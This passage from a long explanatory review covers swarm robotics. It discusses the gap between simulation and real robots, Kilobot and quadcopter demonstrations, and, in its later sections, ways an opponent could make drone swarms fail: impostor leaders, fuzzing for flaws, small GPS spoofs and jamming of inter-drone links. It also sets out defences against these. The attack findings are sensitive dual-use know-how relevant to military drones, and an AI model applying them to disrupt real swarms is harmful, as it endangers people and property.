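| Spread out without losing contact | Area covered by the largest connected group | The expert with modules and the evolved network did best |
| Cover the floor except for black patches | Average distance from any point to the nearest robot | All four within a few centimetres |
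| Cover a square and the edge of a circle | Average distances within each shape | The evolved network did significantly worse than the others |
| Gather on a black patch | Robots on the patch, added up over the run | AutoMoDe-Vanilla slightly ahead of both experts; the evolved network far behind |

Over all five tasks, the experts restricted to modules came first, AutoMoDe-Vanilla second, and the evolved networks and unrestricted experts last. Francesca and colleagues had expected the unrestricted experts to do very well, but their programs, which scored well in simulation, failed on the robots. So even people who know both the rules and the robots can misjudge what a swarm will do if they have seen it only in simulation. The study had only five experts, each with about two years' experience, and in ordinary work they would have tested their programs on the robots and corrected them. Nobody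 could make such corrections for a swarm sent into surroundings where it could not be tested first.

AutoMoDe-Vanilla's advantage seems to come from the form of its controller rather than from a better search procedure. In *AutoMoDe*, a supplement to an earlier paper on the method, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) used Vanilla's search procedure to train neural networks, and these did no better than the evolved ones.

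More advanced ways of evolving networks haven't closed the gap between simulation and real robots. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compares nine variants on five tasks, again with 20 e-pucks, and includes robots that wandered at random as a control. In simulation, all nine were clearly better than random wandering. On the real robots, they were at most slightly better, and the differences between them disappeared.

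The random wanderers performed about the same in both settings, so the simulator can't have been wildly wrong. Hasselmann and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a search procedure exploits peculiarities of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. For example, simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, whereas real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots were also identical and moved in orderly circles, but real robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors, and their paths were squashed and irregular. Both discrepancies grew worse where robots crowded together, so the interactions that a swarm depends on also widened the reality gap.

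A design built from modules has fewer ways to exploit such peculiarities, and its performance fell much less. Designers who want a predictable swarm therefore have a reason to limit the range of behaviours a controller can produce, even if it scores somewhat lower in simulation.

### Forecasting the drop

The loss in performance from simulation to reality varies between controllers, which makes it harder to allow for than a constant loss of, say, 20 percent. According to *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), one controller may outperform another in simulation but do worse in reality. Comparing two designs in simulation can therefore lead to choosing the worse one.

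One remedy is to test each controller in a second simulator that deliberately differs from the one used to design it, which Ligot calls a pseudo-reality. The second simulator needn't be more accurate than the first. A controller that depends on a quirk of the first will probably do badly in one that lacks it. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested this on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all of which had already run on real robots. Pseudo-realities predicted real performance more accurately than the original simulators did.

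This is encouraging, because the forecasts were compared with many real outcomes. But they predict only a score, so an operator can't learn from them that the robots will bunch up against a wall. Testing in a second simulator reveals only weaknesses that its differences from the first happen to expose. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, regard pseudo-reality as a partial remedy that cannot guarantee how real robots will behave.

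### A thousand small robots and thirty drones

Some large swarms have done what their designers intended. The best known is made up of Kilobots. According to Millard, each Kilobot is not much larger than a coin, contains less than 15 dollars' worth of parts, moves on vibrating legs and signals to its neighbours by bouncing infrared light off the ground. In *Programmable Self-Assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm*, Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014) had 1,024 of them arrange themselves into flat shapes, including a starfish and the letter K.

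Every Kilobot had the same program and the same picture of the shape. Four robots, placed by hand, marked the origin of a shared coordinate system. Robots on the outside of the group then moved along its edge, calculated their positions from their distances to robots already in place, and stopped at a free spot in the shape. Building one shape took about twelve hours.

With so many robots, rare faults became common. If each robot has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during a run, at least one will break down in 1 percent of runs with ten robots and 64 percent of runs with 1,024. Slow robots caused traffic jams along the edge, and others strayed off course, so the program had to let nearby robots detect these problems and work around them. Nobody could have predicted where each robot would end up, but the shape was known in advance because the designers had programmed it into every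 robot. The task also tolerated breakdowns better than the beacon task did, because a robot that stops working in its proper place in the starfish does no harm.

Drones in the open air have less time to correct mistakes. *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 quadcopters that flew as a flock without central control. Each drone found its own position by satellite, exchanged positions and velocities with others by radio, and computed its own course. The team included Tamás Vicsek, whose model of aligned particles dates from 1995.

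Textbook flocking rules are unreliable on real drones. Each drone receives its neighbours' positions by radio after a short delay and can't change speed instantly, so it tends to overshoot. Its neighbours then react late to the overshoot, and the flock can start to oscillate or drones can collide. One team added a rule that keeps the speed difference between drones small enough for them to eliminate by braking in the distance left between them. The team also had the drones treat walls and obstacles as if they were other drones to align with.

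The resulting model had eleven adjustable numbers, which affected one another too much for anyone to set them by hand. An evolutionary search tried many combinations in a simulator that included delays, sensor errors and limited acceleration. It scored each flock on several measures, including collisions, speed and whether the group stayed together, and multiplied the scores so that a high score for speed could not make up for a poor one for collisions. The settings it found worked on the real drones.

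This result is compatible with the e-puck results, although a computer tuned the controllers in simulation in both cases. Here it adjusted only eleven numbers within rules that people had written, whereas even the simplest networks that Hasselmann and colleagues tested had 50 connections and no built-in rules. The success fits the view that restricted designs cross the reality gap more easily, but doesn't prove it, because nobody flew an unrestricted controller on the same drones for comparison.

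### Beyond the test site

Researchers have since built many kinds of swarms, including underwater ones and ones with computer vision, but Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no commercial or industrial deployment by mid-2025. They describe a further obstacle, the "deployment gap", in which control software that works on one kind of real robot may fail on another, even if no simulator was involved. A successful trial is therefore evidence about that program on that machine, and a manufacturer who changes the motors or the camera has to repeat at least part of the testing.

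Laboratory swarms are also unusually crowded. The e-puck arenas had an area of 4.9 square metres for 20 robots, or about one robot every half a metre, which is seven times a robot's width. Many proposed uses, such as search and rescue, would spread the robots much more thinly. Collisions and clustering should then matter less, but a drone that drifts off would have fewer neighbours to keep it in the group. Kegeleirs and Birattari expect sparse swarms to need different control strategies altogether, so results from crowded arenas may not help to predict how sparse swarms behave.

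Controlled trials are best at explaining particular failures. Bjerknes and Winfield could attribute the long delays to dead motors because they had disabled the motors themselves and had run the same swarm with other faults. They could not say how often motors would fail in use, and ten runs would be too few to reveal a rare fault. No number of extra runs would make their results a forecast of how hundreds of armed drones behave in battle, because the faults in these experiments either were chosen by the experimenters or happened by chance. An opponent would look for the faults that do the most damage, and might cripple a drone but leave it transmitting rather than destroy it.

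## Experiments on steering a swarm through a few members or false signals

An opponent may be able to redirect a swarm without interfering with most of its drones. Animals that travel together often follow a few members that know the way. Drones with similar rules might follow a drone that the opponent controls, or one of their own that the opponent has deceived.

### A few informed members can lead a group

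Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, asked how a migrating group finds its way when few members know the route and the others can't tell which ones do. Their simulated animals follow the usual rules of separation, alignment and cohesion. A few also have a preferred direction, which they balance against what their neighbours are doing:

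$$\mathbf{d}' = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{d}} + \omega\,\mathbf{g}}{|\hat{\mathbf{d}} + \omega\,\mathbf{g}|}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction these rules give, $\mathbf{g}$ is the preferred direction and $\omega$ is the weight on the preference. If an informed animal's neighbours would lead it north but it prefers east, it heads 27 degrees east of north when $\omega$ is 0.5 and 45 degrees when $\omega$ is 1.

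Because the uninformed animals have no preference of their own, a small but steady bias in a few members can turn the whole group. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with a given accuracy, though the number needed may still rise with group size. In real honeybee swarms, about 5 percent of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest.

Leaders can also steer too strongly. With five informed animals in a group of 50, a higher $\omega$ made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up. An impostor that turns too sharply may therefore lose its followers.

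Couzin and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 in which two sets of five informed animals preferred different directions. The group took the average when the two directions were close together and picked one at random when they were far apart. Adding a sixth animal to one set was enough to make the group choose that set's direction. An observer who knew about all eleven informed animals could predict this choice, but one who missed the sixth would expect both directions to be equally likely.

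### Robots among cockroaches

Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, tried something similar with live animals. They put 16 cockroaches in a round arena a metre across with two shelters, each big enough for the whole group. In other trials, they replaced four of the insects with small robots covered in filter paper that carried cockroach scent. They ran 30 three-hour trials of each kind.

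Cockroaches stay longer in a shelter if it is dark and if they have company. In the model that Halloy and colleagues used, each insect leaves shelter $i$ at the rate

$$Q_i = \frac{\theta_i}{1 + \rho\left(\dfrac{x_i + \beta r_i}{S_i}\right)^{n}}$$

where $x_i$ and $r_i$ are the numbers of cockroaches and robots inside, $S_i$ is the shelter's capacity, and $\theta_i$ is the highest leaving rate, which is lower for a darker shelter. The constants $\rho$ and $n$ set how much company matters, and $\beta$ sets how much a robot counts compared with a cockroach. If $n$ is 2 and $\rho$ is large, doubling the company cuts the leaving rate to about a quarter. A shelter that gains a few more occupants early on therefore tends to keep them and attract the rest.

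The robots followed the same kind of rule. When both shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups clearly settled on one of them in 28 of 30 trials. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it.

| Group | Chose the darker shelter | Chose the lighter shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cockroaches | 73 percent | 27 percent |
| 12 cockroaches and 4 robots | 39 percent | 61 percent |

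The robots more than doubled how often the group chose the shelter that cockroaches like less. But the sample was small. Groups without robots made a choice in only 22 trials, and they chose that shelter in six of them (27 percent). The robots also made up a quarter of the group, so the experiment doesn't show that a tiny minority could have swayed it.

In the other 39 percent of trials, the robots followed the cockroaches into the darker shelter because the robots, like the cockroaches, stayed longer where they had company. Simulations of the model also produced both outcomes. Someone who knew every rule could therefore estimate how often the robots would prevail, but could not predict the result of the next trial.

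### Why a drone cannot tell a leader from an impostor

The cockroaches recognised one another by scent, and tests with unscented robots confirmed that it mattered, but the experimenters could copy it. Couzin's simulated animals made no such check. They could follow whichever member knew the way because they didn't need to identify it. A drone that treats its neighbours' movements as information has the same weakness, because it can't tell whether a neighbour is turning towards the target or towards a trap.

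Drones can sign their radio messages cryptographically, and a signature is much harder to copy than a scent. However, it proves only which drone sent a message, not that the message is true. A drone with a spoofed sensor will sign a false position, and an enemy who has captured a drone and its keys can sign any message. A drone that steers by watching its neighbours has no signature to check. A member can also mislead the swarm without being hostile, as when the e-pucks with dead motors held back the rest of their swarm.

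### Searching swarm software for failures

Security researchers look for such weaknesses with fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that runs a program many times under varied conditions and uses the results to select the next test. Jung, Ahad and colleagues applied fuzzing to published swarm programs in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022). They kept only four of the 26 programs that ran, because in the others the drones did not cooperate or the program had no way to include an outside object.

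Jung and colleagues' tool adds an outside drone that flies near the swarm without hitting it. A mission fails if a swarm drone crashes into another or into an obstacle, or if the mission takes more than twice its usual time. After testing each swarm program for 24 hours, they had found 42 distinct flaws, all of which the developers confirmed.

Some of these were oversights that a careful reader of the code could have noticed. In Adaptive Swarm, a program for flying in formation, the lead drone had no rule for avoiding its followers, because the developers assumed it would always be ahead of them. In SocraticSwarm, a search program, drones bid for tasks. A crashed drone could still win a task, and the others would then wait for it indefinitely.

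Other flaws came from combining rules that were each reasonable on their own. Adaptive Swarm adds a pull towards the goal to a push away from each nearby object, much like the weighted sum in many flocking programs. The total can point straight at an obstacle even though each push points away from an object.

The repairs also interfered with one another. Each one removed the flaw it was meant for, but when Jung and colleagues applied all of them to Adaptive Swarm at once, the swarm still got stuck. One repair made the drones wait for stragglers and another made them turn away from obstacles earlier, so the swarm often stalled. Testing each repair separately would not have revealed this problem. The researchers then halved the size of two adjustments, and another 24-hour search found no flaws, which is encouraging but does not prove that none remain.

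Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, measured how much a deliberate search matters. They ran Adaptive Swarm with four drones under three conditions:

| Condition | Missions that failed |
|---|---|
| No outside drone | 1 of 50 (2 percent) |
| Outside drone placed at random | 278 of 2,000 (14 percent) |
| Outside drone placed by the search tool | 1,803 of 2,000 (90 percent) |

A designer who had tested only random disturbances would have expected about one mission in seven to fail, but an opponent with a good search tool could make nine in ten fail. Across three programs and several swarm sizes, 2 to 6 percent of missions failed when undisturbed, and 52 to 99.9 percent failed when the tool disturbed them.

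The position of the disturbed drone and the size of the swarm both helped to predict vulnerability. Disturbing the drone with the most influential position in the network of close neighbours did more harm than disturbing one at random. Larger swarms failed more often, and in one program the failure rate rose from 52 percent with six drones to 87 percent with ten. The kind of failure could also change with size. Collisions between swarm members made up only 10 percent of Adaptive Swarm's failures with four drones but 68 percent with eight, so designers who tested only the smaller swarm would have misjudged the main danger in the larger one.

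All of these were research programs, and one had no rule to stop its drones from hitting each other. Both teams reproduced some of the failures with small real drones, but the failure rates come from simulation and don't show how often a military swarm would fail.

### One false position, a crash elsewhere

A swarm can also fail without any outside drone nearby. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated a false satellite signal that shifts one drone's measured position by 5 or 10 metres. Most defences ignore errors this small because ordinary satellite navigation has errors of the same size. The deceived drone sends its position to the others, which adjust their courses. The researchers counted a failure only if other drones crashed or stopped making progress, so the deceived drone might appear to work normally.

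They tested two sets of rules. One was the flocking model from 2018 that had guided 30 real quadcopters, in the version built into a swarm simulator. The other was an older method by Olfati-Saber, in which drones and obstacles attract or repel one another. No mission failed without interference. In a hundred missions for each setting, the tool found a way to cause a failure in the following percentages:

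| Swarm | 2018 model, 5 m error | 2018 model, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 28 | 49 | 61 | 75 |
| 10 drones | 42 | 65 | 87 | 99 |
| 15 drones | 83 | 94 | 97 | 100 |

These figures show how often the tool found at least one harmful combination of drones and timing, not the chance that any given false signal would cause a crash. For five drones and a 10-metre error under the 2018 model, a random search succeeded in only 8 percent of missions. The two methods were also tested on different missions, one with a single obstacle and the other with fourteen, so the table cannot show which method is safer.

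The effect of swarm size is also hard to interpret, because all the swarms started within the same space and the larger ones were therefore denser. The tool also had more combinations to try in larger swarms. There are 20 ways to choose one drone to deceive and another to endanger in a swarm of five, but 210 in a swarm of fifteen. If density is the main cause, flying farther apart would help. Yao and colleagues also found that missions were more vulnerable when a drone normally passes close to an obstacle. Designers can check for this before launch.

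The failures came from how the rules rank staying with the flock against avoiding obstacles. In the 2018 model, the pull towards the flock can outweigh the push away from an obstacle, so a drone may fly into the obstacle while following a neighbour that seems to have drifted away. The Olfati-Saber method puts avoiding obstacles first, but then a drone may stop in front of an obstacle and another may hit the stopped drone. Changing the order of priorities would therefore not remove the problem.

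The team's 2023 version of the tool found no failures with the Olfati-Saber method, but its successor found them in an average of 86.5 percent of missions. So when a search finds no failures, the swarm may be safe or the search may have missed them.

In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) tested two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA and GLAS, in simulators and on small real drones. One piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide, and false data could do harm even when it stayed within normal sensor noise. The researchers traced the problems to five design flaws.

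Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the swarm's mission and control program, and Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its route. Keeping this information secret would make attacks harder, but secrecy is weak protection once an enemy can recover a crashed drone. Yao and colleagues recommend checking satellite-based position readings against other onboard sensors, accounting for sensor errors when choosing the rules' settings, and protecting navigation more strictly on missions that pass close to obstacles.

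### Discarding extreme values

Drones often have to agree on a number, such as a common speed or altitude. If each drone repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' values, a single member that never changes its value can pull all the others towards it. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it sends false or inconsistent information. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call a member "malicious" if it sends the same false value to everyone, and Byzantine if it can also send different values to different neighbours.

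LeBlanc and colleagues studied a defence that needs no knowledge of who is lying. Designers choose a number $F$ of false members to guard against, and each drone then follows the steps that *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* lists:

1. Compare the neighbours' values with your own.
2. Discard the $F$ largest of those above your own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
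3. Do the same with the smallest of those below your own.
4. Average what is left, including your own value.

Suppose $F$ is 1 and a drone that holds the value 5 receives 4, 6 and 100. A plain average of all four values is 28.75. The rule discards 4 and 100 and averages 5 and 6, which gives 5.5.

A liar can avoid having its value discarded by sending a less extreme one, but then it can do little harm. If the receiving drone keeps a false value above its own, it must have discarded another that was at least as high, and with only one liar, that other value came from an honest drone. Every value it keeps therefore lies within the range of the honest ones, and so does its new average.

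This guarantee no longer holds when more drones send false values than the designers allowed for. If the drone receives 4, 6, 99 and 100, it discards 4 and 100 but keeps 99, and its new value is 36.7.

The honest drones have to agree as well as stay within a safe range. Whether they agree depends on which drones each one can hear. Suppose ten drones form two groups of five. Each drone hears everyone in its own group and one drone in the other, with a different partner for each. One group starts at an altitude of 100 metres and the other at 120. Every drone hears one value that differs from its own, discards it as extreme, and stays where it is. The groups never agree, even though no drone is sending false values. Yet this network is well connected by the usual measure, since an enemy would have to remove five drones to cut any other drone off from the rest.

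If each drone heard two members of the other group, it would discard one of their values and move towards the other. LeBlanc and colleagues turned this idea into an exact condition called robustness. For one malicious member, it applies to any two separate groups of drones picked from the swarm. Either every drone in one of the groups must hear at least two drones outside its own group, or at least two drones across both groups must do so. In a fixed network, the honest drones are certain to agree if this condition holds, and they can fail to agree if it doesn't. For $F$ malicious members, "at least two" becomes "at least $F+1$" in both places.

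Designers can check this condition for a planned formation before launch. But drones move and jamming can remove links, so the network may later stop meeting the condition.

The method also does not protect against the false positions in Yao's simulations. Each drone is the only one that reports its own position, so its neighbours all receive the same wrong figure and have no other to compare it with. They would need an independent measurement, for instance from a camera or a radio that measures distance.

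### Making liars pay

Discarding extremes takes no account of a drone's past messages, so a drone that has sent a hundred false messages is treated the same as one that has sent none. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots recorded one another's contributions on a blockchain, a ledger of which each robot holds a copy and which no single robot can rewrite.

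The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to estimate what fraction was white. Each robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program stored in the ledger compared the estimates and returned tokens to robots whose estimates it rated as useful. Robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result. Strobel and colleagues showed that this worked with up to 24 real robots, and they used simulations to study swarms of more than 100 and longer periods. According to Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), the robots neutralised the harmful members without human intervention, so the method could in principle work in a swarm that has lost contact with its operators.

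The task suited the method because the fraction of white tiles stays the same while every robot samples it, so honest estimates should eventually converge. Drones that report on different parts of a valley have no such common answer. The ledger also takes time and radio traffic to keep up to date, and Strobel and colleagues logged how much data the robots exchanged for this purpose. Drones on a collision course can't wait for the next update as wheeled robots can. If the swarm splits, the parts can no longer share one up-to-date record. An enemy could also send good estimates until a critical moment, then send false ones, and a majority of liars could make the honest robots look dishonest.

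### The warning from one drone

Both defences assume that an honest drone will roughly agree with the others. This is reasonable when all the drones measure the same thing, but a swarm spreads out so that its members can see different things.

Suppose the numbers in the earlier example are each drone's estimate, in metres, of the tallest obstacle ahead. Three drones see only trees and report 4, 5 and 6. The fourth has seen a mast and correctly reports 100. The filter discards the 100 and gives 5.5, as it did when the fourth drone was lying, because the number is the same in both cases. Using the plain average, 28.75, would also send the swarm into the mast. The safe choice here is to use the highest report, but then a single lying drone could make the whole swarm climb to any height.

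The same trade-off applies to leadership. A rule that requires several neighbours to agree, like a higher startle threshold in fish, would prevent a lone impostor from leading the swarm, but it could also prevent a lone scout from doing so.

Designers can reduce the trade-off by handling warnings separately from the values that the drones average. A warning could include the camera image that triggered it for other drones to examine, or it could prompt a second drone to go and look. The swarm could slow down in the meantime, which would do little harm if the warning were false.

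How much a swarm should trust a warning from a single drone depends on how often such warnings are true. If one flight in 50 meets a danger that only one drone can see, and one in 200 includes a drone that reports a false danger, four out of five lone warnings are true and the swarm should usually heed them. But an enemy who learns this can send more false warnings, so figures from peacetime flights would no longer apply. Even if the swarm only stops to check each warning, the enemy benefits, because repeated stops may drain the batteries before the search is finished.

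## What happens when the links inside a swarm are jammed

An opponent who cannot deceive a swarm may still be able to jam its communications. A jammer transmits radio noise so that the drones' receivers cannot pick out real signals. If it blocks only the operator's signal, the drones can keep coordinating with one another. If it also blocks the signals between drones, the swarm may split into smaller swarms or into drones flying alone.

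The operator's link is usually easier to jam than the links between drones because it is longer. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 5 kilometres from a drone, its nearest neighbour is 50 metres away and both transmit with equal power, the neighbour's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. A jammer that can just drown out the operator would have to come 100 times closer to drown out the neighbour. The difference shrinks as the swarm spreads out, and with 500 metres between drones the neighbour's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's.

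The few outdoor demonstrations that Verbruggen reviewed in 2019 assumed good communications and used simplified surroundings or fewer drones. They are therefore weak evidence about jamming, and much of what can be said about broken links rests on mathematics and simulation.

### How close a swarm is to splitting

Engineers describe the links in a swarm as a graph, in which each drone is a point and each working link is a line between two points. The swarm is connected if a message can get from any drone to any other, through intermediaries if necessary. A number called the algebraic connectivity measures how well connected it is. Give every drone $i$ a number $z_i$, so that the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest value that this fraction can take:

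$$\lambda_2 = \min_{z} \frac{\sum_{\text{links } ij} (z_i - z_j)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared differences across the links. If the swarm has split into halves, we can assign 1 to every drone in one half and −1 to every drone in the other. No link then joins two different numbers, so the fraction is zero. In a connected swarm, the numbers must differ across at least one link, so the fraction is always above zero. The algebraic connectivity is therefore zero exactly when the graph has split.

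| Links between four drones | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|
| Every drone linked to every other | 4 |
| Ring | 2 |
| Line | 0.59 |
| Line with any link cut | 0 |

Olfati-Saber (2004) notes in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems* that algebraic connectivity also sets how fast drones reach agreement when they repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. If jamming cuts one link in a ring of four drones, the ring becomes a line and agreement takes 3.4 times as long. Cutting any second link splits the swarm. In a line of 40 drones, the algebraic connectivity is only about 0.006, so agreement takes about 95 times as long as in a line of four. A jammer can therefore make a swarm very slow to agree without splitting it.

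A drone can't work out the algebraic connectivity from its own links. Each drone has two neighbours whether six drones form a ring or two separate triangles, but the algebraic connectivity is 1 for the ring and 0 for the triangles, because the swarm has split. The alpha algorithm fails for the same reason, since it only counts neighbours. To notice a split, drones would have to pass on lists of every member they had recently heard from, directly or through others.

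### Flocks that break up without any jamming

Olfati-Saber first analysed rules that make each drone keep a set distance from its neighbours and match their velocities. These cover all three of Reynolds's rules, but a group of more than about ten drones breaks up under them from most starting positions. In one simulation, 40 drones that started at random positions ended up as nine small flocks and three single drones.

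These drones lost contact because their range was limited, as it is for real drones, and not because of jamming. Once two groups are out of range and moving apart, no rule brings them back together. Olfati-Saber's proof that these drones end up with the same velocity assumes that the flock stays connected and compact throughout. The proofs for Vicsek's rule make a similar assumption.

The remedy is to give every drone the same goal, a point that may be fixed or moving. The acceleration of drone $i$ becomes

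$$a_i = s_i + m_i - c_1(x_i - x_g) - c_2(v_i - v_g)$$

Here $s_i$ is the spacing rule, $m_i$ the velocity-matching rule, $x_i$ and $v_i$ the drone's position and velocity, and $x_g$ and $v_g$ those of the goal. The positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly the goal pulls. With this addition, Olfati-Saber proved that the drones stay within a fixed distance of their common centre and end up with the same velocity, wherever they start. In a simulation, 150 drones that started mostly out of contact with one another formed a single connected flock within four seconds.

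Drones can stay close together without staying linked, however. Olfati-Saber conjectured, but did not prove, that the flock always settles into one connected network. If jamming reduces the drones' radio range to less than the spacing between them, even a compact swarm has no links.

A shared goal replaces some of the messages the drones would otherwise need to exchange. They need to receive it only once, at the start, and each then calculates for itself how the goal moves. This makes losing contact with the operator fairly easy to plan for. Drones that all have the same goal will head for it together, even if the operator has since learned that the crashed aircraft is in the next valley. Their movement is then easy to predict, although it no longer serves the mission.

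It is more dangerous if a new goal reaches only some of the drones before the jamming starts, and this can be worse than if it reaches none. Under the rule above, the pull towards the goal grows with distance, whereas the pull between neighbours ends at the edge of their range. The swarm will therefore split if the old and new goals are far enough apart.

Each drone also has to know its own position to fly towards the goal. A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but the errors add up. If two drones' estimates are off by 100 metres in opposite directions, the drones will aim for points 200 metres apart, even though they have the same goal coordinates in memory. If the goal is moving, the drones also need accurate clocks. At a goal speed of 20 metres a second, a clock error of one second puts the goal's expected position off by 20 metres.

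If jamming removes every link, the spacing and velocity-matching terms disappear and only the pull towards the goal remains. All the drones then head for the same point, with nothing to keep them apart. Designers can prevent this by giving each drone its own position relative to the goal, or by having drones detect their neighbours with cameras instead of radio.

### Two groups that each agree

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006) require a value reached by consensus to depend on the state of all the members. A swarm that has split cannot reach such a value, but the drones in each part can wrongly register that they have.

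Suppose four drones estimate how many kilometres up a valley a wreck lies, and their estimates are 0, 2, 8 and 10. If they are connected and keep averaging their estimates, they all reach 5. If jamming separates the first two from the last two, one pair reaches 1 and the other reaches 9. The pairs then fly to places 8 kilometres apart, although each drone's estimate matches that of the only other drone it can still contact.

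The damage depends on which drones the jamming separates. For example, if four drones start with readings of 0, 2, 8 and 10 and average them across working links, the whole group agrees on 5. If jamming leaves 0 linked to 10 and 2 to 8, both pairs still agree on 5 and the split does no harm. If 0 is linked to 8 and 2 to 10, the pairs agree on 4 and 6. The most harmful split links 0 to 2 and 8 to 10, so the pairs agree on 1 and 9. This split is a likely one, because drones that are close together will probably take similar readings and also keep their links longest.

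If contact returns before any drone has acted on its estimate, averaging 1, 1, 9 and 9 gives 5 again. But if the two pairs have already flown to their separate destinations, they may be too far apart to regain contact.

Jamming can also cause a task auction to assign the same task to more than one drone. Suppose drones A, B, C and D are 300, 500, 400 and 700 metres from a bridge that one of them should inspect. If all four are connected, A wins because it is nearest. If jamming separates A and B from C and D, A wins in one group and C in the other, so both go. In a search, this wastes some battery power. In an attack, two drones may strike a target for which the planners had approved only one.

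A split can also leave a task undone. Suppose A wins the auction, jamming cuts it off from the others, and it crashes on the way. The other drones can't tell whether a silent drone is merely jammed or has been destroyed. If they are programmed to treat it as still working, no drone inspects the bridge. If they are programmed to treat it as lost, they will repeat the work of every drone that is only jammed.

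Designers can rule out duplicate attacks with a majority rule, under which a group may act only if it contains more than half of the drones launched, since two separate groups can't both be that large. If a swarm of 20 splits into 12 and 8, the larger group continues and the smaller one returns to base. But if the enemy has shot down four drones and the other 16 split into 9 and 7, neither group has the 11 it needs and the mission ends. The rule lets designers decide in advance what each group will do, even though they cannot foresee where the swarm will split.

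### Partial and one-way jamming

Jamming often blocks some messages and lets others through. Suppose each drone broadcasts its position ten times a second, and each message has the same independent chance of getting lost. At 50 percent loss, a drone hears nothing from a given neighbour for a whole second in about one second out of 1,000. At 90 percent loss, this happens in about 35 percent of seconds. These gaps stay rare over a wide range of loss rates and then quickly become common, so a successful test at 50 percent loss gives little reason for confidence at 90 percent.

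The timing of message losses matters as much as their number. A jammer that transmits for 30 seconds and then pauses for 30 blocks half the messages, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 600 metres each time it is cut off. A test report that gives only the average loss rate would not distinguish this pattern from losses spread evenly over time.

Jamming may also cut a link in one direction only. A drone close to a jammer can lose the ability to receive messages while its broadcasts still reach neighbours farther from the noise. Olfati-Saber's results assume that all links work both ways, as they do when every drone has the same range. In the valley example, if the drone that estimates 10 can transmit but not receive, it never changes its value, and the other three gradually move from 0, 2 and 8 to 10. A jammed drone can therefore take over a vote just as a drone that sends false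 messages can, even though it is working properly and reporting its actual estimate.

### Coordinating by sight

Drones that watch their neighbours through cameras don't need radio links to flock. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated 40 wheeled robots that coordinated this way. Each robot sensed the positions of neighbours within 4 metres and worked out their headings from how those positions changed. Every two seconds, it adopted the average of its own heading and theirs. Robots connected by these sightings, directly or through others, eventually moved in the same direction.

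With this method, robots could mistake a neighbour's movement to correct its spacing for a change of heading. The researchers therefore had the operator decide when to apply the spacing rules. A swarm that has lost its operator would need a rule for this decision.

Sight also has a short range. A drone 30 centimetres wide and 100 metres away is less than two pixels wide to a camera that has 1,000 pixels across a 90-degree view. Coloured markings, like those reported on Russia's V2U attack drones, might make neighbours easier to recognise, but they don't help in smoke or darkness. If the cameras face forwards, drones can't see those behind them, so the links work in only one direction.

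A drone can see where its neighbour is and how it is moving, but not what the neighbour has detected or bid. A swarm that coordinates by sight could therefore keep flocking under jamming, but it could not use an auction to divide up work unless its drones also signalled with lights.

Swarm members might also communicate by sound. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), describes small robots called s-bots that have loudspeakers, microphones and infrared sensors. Researchers used an evolutionary search to find controllers that would make simulated s-bots gather. One of the resulting behaviours produced a single moving group, but another produced several stationary clusters.

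### How a split swarm can regroup

Robots can also gather by following written rules. Kolling and colleagues describe a method in which each robot moves towards the centre of the smallest circle that encloses its neighbours. The method's designers proved that the robots all end up in one place if they can sense or receive their neighbours' positions and there are no obstacles. A later method needs only a sensor that detects whether another robot is within a narrow range ahead.

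But a rule like this brings together only robots that can detect one another. Two subgroups that are out of contact would gather in two different places, and every drone would behave as if the swarm had reunited. To regroup, the subgroups need information they already share, such as a meeting point stored before launch.

Olfati-Saber's shared goal can bring separated drones back together. In one simulation, 150 drones split up to pass six round obstacles on the way to their goal and formed a single flock again on the far side after about 42 seconds. None of them hit an obstacle. The drones did not need to know that they had split, because they were all heading for the same goal.

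The same rules can also trap a flock behind a wide wall or a hollow obstacle, because the pull towards the goal and the push away from the obstacle can balance. A meeting point high above open ground would avoid this, but the drones' position estimates would still drift. If drift leaves two subgroups 200 metres apart and their cameras can recognise drones only up to 50 metres away, each may circle where it calculates the meeting point to be and never find the other. Flying in a widening spiral would give them a better chance of meeting.

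### What people can see when contact returns

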